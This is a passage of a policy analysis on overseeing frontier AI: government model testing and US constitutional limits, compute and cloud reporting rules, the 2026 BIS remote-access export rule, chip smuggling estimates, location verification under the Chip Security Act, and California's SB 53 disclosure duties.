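Compulsory access could also make leaks more likely. In a voluntary test, a company that distrusts a government's security can withhold its model weights or offer only supervised access. Under a badly written law, it might have to send the weights to several countries, and a thief would only need to break into the one with the weakest security.

Legislators can reduce the risk of leaks by having officials inspect models at the developer's premises, so that the weights stay on the company's machines. Burnham has suggested that independent experts could check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedded experts might become too friendly with their hosts, so the state or another independent body should employ them, and they should rotate between companies. The British government also proposes to limit international information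 sharing under its cybersecurity bill to listed partner countries in Europe and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. This would reduce the number of places from which secrets could leak, but would not prevent leaks within the listed countries.

A government could also misuse what it obtains. If a test revealed an unfixed flaw, an intelligence agency might want to keep it secret and use it against a foreign target, while the company and the public would want it repaired. Political interference is another risk. China's assessment checks for privacy breaches and forbidden political content in the same procedure. A democratic government that could demand changes after a test might be tempted to complain about a model's answers on immigration or the prime minister.

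These are reasons to limit the power rather than reject it. A law could restrict tests to named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and require officials to report flaws to the developer by a deadline. It could also let the developer challenge a demand in court and require the government to publish how many demands it makes. The EU's rules partly limit the power by requiring a request for access to state its purpose and reasons.

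### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress would not share Britain's difficulty in reaching the leading American developers, but its law would have to satisfy the Constitution, starting with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, which also protects business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the workplace under a neutral plan.

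The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining. It refused to add hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), and held that hotel owners must be able to seek a neutral review before the city can punish them for refusing to show their guest records. AI development does not have the long history of close regulation that gun dealing has, so a law that let officials arrive unannounced and copy a model's weights would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. A written demand with a clear purpose, a deadline and a chance to go to court first would be much more likely to survive one.

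The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. A company that submitted data knowing the government might disclose it had a weak claim to compensation, but its claim was much stronger for data it submitted in the years when the law promised confidentiality. If Congress promised to keep a developer's training methods secret and an agency then passed them to a rival, the government might have to compensate the developer.

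The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually accept rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its product, but look more critically at rules that require it to express a view on a disputed subject. A duty to let officials test a model in private would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion on whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

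## Reporting training runs, data centres and cloud customers

Officials can test only the models they know about, so governments have also tried to make companies report large training runs, the data centres that could host them, or the customers who rent the chips.

### Why governments can count compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why hardware is easier to oversee than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and their speed is known. Sellers can refuse to supply them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Only a few companies design and make the leading chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws roughly 30 megawatts with its cooling, about as much as 25,000 American homes, so the electricity company will know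 about it.

Each company involved in a training run knows something different. The developer knows how much compute it plans to use, when, and for what kind of model. The data centre's owner knows how many chips are on the site and how they are connected, but may not know what its tenants do with them. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how many hours.

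*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries between developers and the state. Providers could keep records, verify their customers' identities, protect the systems they host and cut off customers who break the rules. They already record most of the necessary information for billing. The proposal works less well for a developer such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres and so has no outside provider.

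### The American rules of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to report who held the model's weights, what they did to protect them and how the model performed in safety tests.

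The order required anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, for machines in a single data centre joined by a fast network.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports from developers. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a permanent reporting system. A company would notify BIS each quarter if it had carried out a reportable activity or planned to do so within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

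A separate proposal, from January 2024, was a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised either proposal. This ended the order's instruction to collect reports on training runs and clusters. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide, so the department could still have finalised them. There is no sign that it has finalised either proposal.

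No federal rule has since restored general reporting on training runs or clusters. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor California's law requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts.

Customer checks have come closer to returning as part of export control. *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would in some cases have required cloud providers to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training. The government never enforced that rule. A year later the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Latham & Watkins says would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology through the cloud. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) told cloud companies that serve foreign users to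 expect customer verification and more record-keeping.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts the reporting duty on the developer, which under Article 52 must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the deadline can fall before training begins. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that never offers the model in the EU does not have to notify the Commission.

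EU energy law separately requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each site's size and energy use to a European database. The 20,000-chip cluster would appear there if it were in Europe, but the database is for monitoring energy efficiency and does not record how many AI chips a site holds.

### A worked example

Suppose each of the 20,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The cluster then delivers

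20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

A run of 10^26 FLOP on this cluster takes about 145 days (1.25 × 10^7 seconds). The cluster's theoretical peak is 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a fifth of the reporting threshold for clusters in the 2023 order. A company could therefore have to report the model but not the cluster it was trained on. Reaching the cluster threshold would have taken 100,000 of these chips, which could finish the run in 29 days.

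| Rule | Who reports | Would officials learn of this run? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, training runs | Developer | Yes, if the planned total is above 10^26 | Revoked |
| 2023 order, clusters | Cluster's owner | No, the peak is too low | Revoked |
| 2024 proposal on cloud customers | American cloud provider | Possibly, if the customer is foreign | Not finalised |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | Yes, if it will offer the model in the EU | In force |
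| November 2026 export rule | Exporter or data centre, when it needs a licence | Only if the developer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in China or another listed place | In force |

The entry for cloud customers is uncertain because the order and the proposal used different tests. Under the order's interim test, a provider would have had to report a foreign customer's model only if its training both required more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that reached 10^20 FLOP/s. This run would not have met the second condition. The Commerce Department's proposal was worded more broadly but left the technical details for later.

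Suppose the developer splits the run and rents 10,000 chips from each of two providers. Each provider supplies 5 × 10^25 operations, half the American threshold, and neither has a reason to think it is hosting a reportable run. Training across two sites is awkward because the chips must keep exchanging updates to the model. But the developer can avoid this by renting all 20,000 chips from one provider for 72 days, then moving the half-trained model to the other.

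The developer's own duty still covers the whole run, because the developer must count all the compute used. But its report depends on its honesty, and the providers' records would not expose a lie unless someone combined them. A government could set the reporting threshold for providers well below the one for developers, perhaps at a tenth of it, and match customers' names across the providers' reports. This would also produce many reports about companies that use large numbers of chips to answer their users' queries, because a bill for computing time does not show whether the chips were used to train a model.

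### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

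One such customer was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rented the chips in a Norwegian data centre from the British company Nscale. Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An identity check based only on the name on the contract would have recorded the customer as a Singapore company.

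The Commerce Department restricted this practice with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) explains that such a rule lets a department skip much of the usual rulemaking process. The public can comment for 60 days after publication, while the rule is in force. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for BIS.

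The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the supply of advanced chips to data centres, wherever they are. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking questions.

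A data centre can also need a licence long after buying its chips. If it starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get one. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case.

"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives an Nvidia H100 about 15,800 TPP, which makes the threshold roughly 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway are about six times the threshold.

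Converting the threshold to operations a second shows how low it is. For 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, it equals

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This threshold is less than one percent of the 2023 order's threshold for computing clusters. At 40 percent utilisation, hardware at this threshold would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

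This rule also makes it harder to split the work across data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer that wanted 20,000 H100-class chips without anyone needing a licence would have to spread them over at least 27 unlinked data centres. Connecting those centres closely enough to train one model might make them count as linked.

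Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them, while *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes monthly reports from the American companies themselves. An American cloud company that ships chips to its own site in Malaysia would fit both descriptions.

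According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the other main exemption also requires reporting, and it covers computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems (software that chooses which products or videos to show people). Nscale might not need a licence if ByteDance used the Norwegian chips only to recommend videos, but the exemption would not apply if ByteDance also used them to train a chatbot.

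### What an export rule tells the government about AI

The rule is an export control, which BIS says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Any information officials gain from it about AI development is a by-product.

Officials could still use licence applications to build a partial picture of which Chinese developers are renting American chips abroad. To decide whether a data centre may serve a Chinese company, BIS needs to know who the customer is and how much computing power it will get. Exporters and data centres must also investigate direct and indirect ownership, which would have connected Spring to ByteDance.

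The rule does not cover most frontier training. It does not apply when an American developer trains a model in the United States, even the largest in the world, or when a European developer does the same in Europe. It also does not cover Chinese-made chips in China. Where it does apply, a licence application may describe the customer's capacity without identifying the model being trained or indicating how dangerous it might be.

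Restrictions can also reduce what officials learn. A data centre that drops its Chinese customers does not need to apply for a licence, and the customers may move to chips that American law does not cover. Some of this may already be happening. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres are "trying to broker it into the US". A rule that only required a report would have given customers less reason to leave, though it would not have kept the chips from them.

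### Early warning and unknown developers

The best argument for reports on training runs is that they arrive early. In the worked example, a developer that reported its training run on the first day would give officials 145 days before the main run ended, plus the time it then spent refining the model. The American testing scheme allows 30 days at most. Evaluators could use the extra months to prepare tests, hire specialists or agree terms of access, though they would not yet know what the model could do.

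Reports from data centres and cloud providers could also reveal developers unknown to officials. The company with 50,000 rented chips from the start of this account could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. Its cluster would peak at 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is too low for even the 2023 order to have required the owner to report it. A reporting threshold one-tenth as high would have covered the cluster.

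Officials can also check two independent reports against each other. If a developer declares a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP but its cloud provider bills it for enough computing time to perform 10^26, officials can ask what the rest was used for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or running a chatbot with many users.

### Objections and replies

#### Privacy

Customers use the cloud for medical records, legal files and political campaigns as well as for AI, and some have good reasons not to identify themselves to a foreign government. The 2024 proposal made this a serious problem because it was not limited to large AI customers. Providers would have had to check every customer to find out who was foreign, and to collect details such as addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. A dissident with a small website could have ended up in the same records as a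 company that trained frontier models.

A high threshold removes most of this objection. At $2 an hour per chip, a customer that rents 750 H100s all year pays about $13 million, so it is almost certainly an organisation. Officials can also learn how many chips a customer used without seeing the data or the model. However, a determined customer could split its rental among many small accounts, and a provider trying to link them would have to look more closely at small customers.

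The Supreme Court's decision on hotel guest records, described in the previous section, suggests that an American provider should have a chance to challenge a demand for customer records before facing a penalty. Foreign customers may want stronger safeguards. If they think an American provider passes too much information to the US government, they can switch to a provider in another country, and the United States then loses both their business and the information about them.

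#### Commercial secrets

A rival that learned when the 145-day run began and how many chips it used could estimate when the new model would be ready and how large it might be. Investors would also pay for this information. The government can reduce the risk by collecting only a few figures, limiting who sees them and punishing leaks. The Defense Production Act already restricts the publication of confidential business information that officials gather under it. Companies often announce their largest data centres themselves, so some of what they would report may already be public.

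#### Cost

A quarterly notice from about 15 companies is cheap compared with training runs that cost more than $100 million each. Customer checks cost more because they apply to many providers and resellers, and tracing a company's ownership through several countries takes skilled work. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains contestable claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful. An operator that relied on the old advice may therefore need lawyers to review past contracts as well as new ones.

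The most serious economic cost attributed to the rule is lost business. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and that analysts expect closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the sector. This is a reason to be careful with licensing, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a duty to report, which would let the customer stay.

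#### Data that no agency can use

Even complete reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Officials can use a list of training runs to see which developers to contact, but someone must also understand the figures, notice when they are inconsistent, and arrange a test. If CAISSI learned of an alarming run by a company that refused to cooperate, it could do little more than warn other agencies.

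Governments have good reason to decide what the reports are for before collecting them. A short notice with the planned compute, the location and a contact person would let a small team choose which developers to approach. Reviewing monthly figures on every large cloud customer would take far more staff and might make the important cases harder to find. The European AI Office can make better use of a notification than CAISI because it can follow up with a binding request for documents.

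#### Models that need less compute

Fixed thresholds become outdated, and even a very low one can miss a useful small model. The distilled model in the earlier example took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company could run that much training in about 104 days on hardware just within the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP, without anyone needing a licence under the data centre provision.

Supporters of reporting can reply that a developer distilling its own frontier model would probably have had to report the original training run, so officials would know where to look for smaller models derived from it. That doesn't help if the developer downloads another company's model or trains on its answers. Officials can find the resulting models only by other means, such as testing models with public weights or following up reports of misuse. Lowering the threshold to cover every such run would bring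 in universities and ordinary businesses, and make the objections about privacy, cost and unusable data much stronger.

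## Tracking where AI chips are

American officials can see from a licence application where an exporter intends to send its chips, but not where the chips will be a year later. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. Supporters of location verification want to close this gap with a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is.

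American authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices are useful only until someone finds them, while location verification could continue for as long as a chip is in use.

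### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a median estimate of 466,000 chips for those years. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, but 378,000 actual chips. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

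Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its researchers first listed the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which involve about 157,000 chips. They reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

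The second calculation started from the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. They then combined the two results, giving more weight to the first.

The 90 percent range for the number of smuggled chips is 211,000 to 1,086,000. It is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggled chips is detected. Each detected chip represents four smuggled chips if a quarter are detected, but ten if a tenth are.

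The total from known cases is also uncertain, because about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips come from two cases whose size is unclear. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though in the indictment they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

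Other estimates are broadly similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI borrowed part of that model, and Zakaria started from its result. The evidence that the trade is large is stronger than the evidence for any particular number. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly.

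### How a chip can prove that it is nearby

The leading method measures how quickly a chip can answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The server signs the message so that the chip can recognise a genuine request.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against a register of chips.

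The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

maximum distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment takes time to pass messages on. A cautious regulator might allow for a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 km a second and would raise the limit to 1,500 km. Hainan, at the southern edge of China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not in China.

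If the answer takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 km away, but it could also be across the street on a congested network, or its owner could have delayed the answer on purpose. A fast answer proves that the chip is near, because a smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, and neither does a missing one, since the chip may be broken, in storage or cut off from the internet for security. Any rule based on this method therefore has to specify what the owner must do when a chip fails the test, such as admit an inspector.

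The servers also have to be close to lawful data centres. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip replied within about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays might use up most of that time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, acknowledges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is much less precise than GPS, but prefers it because it is harder to fool. A GPS receiver only picks up signals, which someone with a transmitter can imitate.

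A more serious weakness is that the secret key can be copied. If smugglers extract it from a chip in Shenzhen and put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can answer on time in place of the missing chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

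### Comparing the ways to check

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with the alternatives. Inspectors can visit a data centre, examine chips sent by post, or view them over video. Companies can use inventory software to track their chips. A chip's location can also be worked out from GPS, the networks it connects to, or timed messages, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

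The researchers judged each method by how accurate, secure and repeatable it was, and by whether officials could verify the result. Only visits and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Visits did not detect more per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is strong evidence about relative cost, as long as the simulations covered the tricks smugglers would use. CSET calls the total cost "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

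For a ping system, CSET wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a seller and a buyer could each assume that the other was keeping track. A third party certified by BIS would run the system's servers to avoid conflicts of interest, and inspectors would follow up suspicious results. CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, and BIS could later make the best one compulsory.

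CSET concludes that tracking would help enforcement by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit tracking's net value, and it thinks these have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in an interview that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

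Congress was close to requiring such checks in December 2026. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Reuters reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and expected a House vote as early as that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills in the package, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so the tracking requirement will probably become law.

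The Act's House sponsor offered a detailed version in June (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Negotiators may have changed it since, as they softened the MATCH Act, the package's bill on chipmaking equipment. The June version gives the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to make it final. Anyone who exports an AI chip made for data centres, or transfers one abroad, would then have to protect it with a "chip security mechanism". Commerce could accept:

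- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another entity Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based verification with a trusted server;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

The Act would therefore not make pings compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, makes a sensible objection to the first option. An owner who knows the date of an audit can bring chips back for it, so inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the basic rule could come as late as the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms, which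 Commerce would study separately, might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

The part of the Act closest to compute monitoring lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record could reveal a large cluster abroad that no developer had reported. It would not help officials find an unreported cluster in the United States, because the Act exempts chips there.

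### The case for tracking and the objections to it

Supporters argue that pings are a cheap way to help BIS, a small agency. CNAS compared the profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, with the agency's annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. Investigators could start with a list of chips that had stopped responding to pings, even if many had stopped for innocent reasons.

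Tracking could also make broad restrictions less necessary. The November 2026 export rule, for example, generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. That reason would be weaker if tracking could show that chips there hadn't moved. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for countries where chips have security mechanisms, but does not require the department to adopt them.

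#### Nvidia and the chip industry

The June text of the Chip Security Act states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a geofence that disables a chip outside a permitted area. That clause does not prohibit Commerce from requiring either one, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this slogan and says the Act explicitly forbids such features, which overstates the protection.

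The basic ping does not need to switch off a chip or read a customer's data, but any code that responds to outside messages gives attackers another target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that flaws in the tracking features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the code small and letting outsiders inspect it.

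The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* provides firmer evidence, reporting that Nvidia announced technology in December 2025 that could meet some of the requirements. The objection that tracking is infeasible is therefore weak, at least for a basic system.

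#### China and other buyers

The industry association also fears that unproven security features would undermine buyers' trust in American chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A year later the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to all three chip bills. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

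Supporters can reply that tracking takes nothing from a lawful buyer, since it only checks compliance with existing restrictions. That reply to the complaint about supply chains is weaker for the whole package than for the Chip Security Act alone, because the package would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Buyers would also still have a reason for distrust, since a hospital in Brazil, for example, may not want a foreign government to keep a record of its computers, even if the record contains no patient data.

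If buyers switch to Chinese chips, American officials can no longer track them. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, so American chips were hard to replace at the time. That may change, and the June text would require Commerce to assess foreign competition every year. The department could waive the rules if tracking placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

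#### What tracking would miss

Tracking would largely miss the chips already in China. A software update could add the ping to some older chips, but anyone running a smuggled chip has a strong reason to refuse it. The Act's duties would apply when a chip was next exported or transferred, and smugglers do not report their transfers. The benefits would therefore grow slowly as new chips replaced old ones.

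A chip can also be where it should be and still serve a user the government wants to exclude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chips that ByteDance rented in Norway would have passed every location check. Officials need customer records or information from the chip about what it is running to detect that kind of use.

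### Chips that record or limit what they compute

Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips can already produce a signed statement of the firmware and security settings they are running, a feature called attestation. Customers use it to check that a cloud provider has not tampered with a machine. Attestation does not show how much training the machine has done.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a fuller record, in which each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and the developer would document the training run in detail. An inspector could then pick some chips, repeat small parts of the training, and check that the results matched the snapshots. A developer that had declared a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could not easily hide one five times as large if the inspector found snapshots that the declared run did not explain.

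Other designs would limit what a chip could do. A chip could be built to exchange data with only a set number of others, so that nobody could build a large training cluster from such chips, or to stop working unless it received a new digital licence every few months. Nvidia tried a simpler limit in 2021, making some gaming chips slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company accidentally released software that disabled the limit on one chip model, and miners eventually found ways around it on the others. People trying to get around a limit on AI training would be better funded than those miners.

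| Mechanism | Position in December 2026 | What it could show or do about a training run | Use in an international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Nvidia has announced technology that could meet some of the Act's requirements | Show that the chips were near a given site | Confirm the location of declared chips |
| Hardware fingerprint | Prototype | Show which chip answered | Detect a copied key |
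| Attestation | In recent Nvidia data-centre chips | Show the firmware and security settings | Check that monitoring software is intact |
| Weight snapshots | Proposal, with tests of the checking methods on small models | Show whether a declared run is consistent with what the chips held | Find undeclared runs on registered chips |
| Limits on cluster size, or expiring licences | Proposals for AI chips | Prevent a run above a set size | Enforce a shared limit |

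Suppose two rival countries agreed not to train any model above a certain size. If each kept a complete register of its chips, inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few. Say a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 150 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 20,000 is

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one chip that took part, and its snapshots could expose the run. But if the 20,000 chips are not on the register, no sample can include them. This is why Shavit's plan also requires monitoring of the chip supply chain, and why the uncertainty about smuggling matters for a treaty as well as for export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved enough chips in two years to build 23 clusters of that size.

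A treaty would also need checks that both sides trust. China is unlikely to accept servers run by a contractor certified by BIS, and the United States would not rely on snapshots from Chinese chips whose design it could not examine. Each would want to inspect the other's hardware but would worry that the other's inspectors might steal model weights or plant something in its own. The Chip Security Act would provide little of what a treaty needs, because it covers American-controlled chips abroad and a treaty would have to cover each country's chips at home.

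## Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents

Legislators have required developers to disclose which dangers they test for and what has gone wrong in their tests. Officials could not learn this from even a complete register of chips, which would show only who could train a frontier model. California's SB 53 contains the four main duties: a developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and leave its staff free to raise concerns.

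### What each duty requires

A large frontier developer in California must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in that case, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

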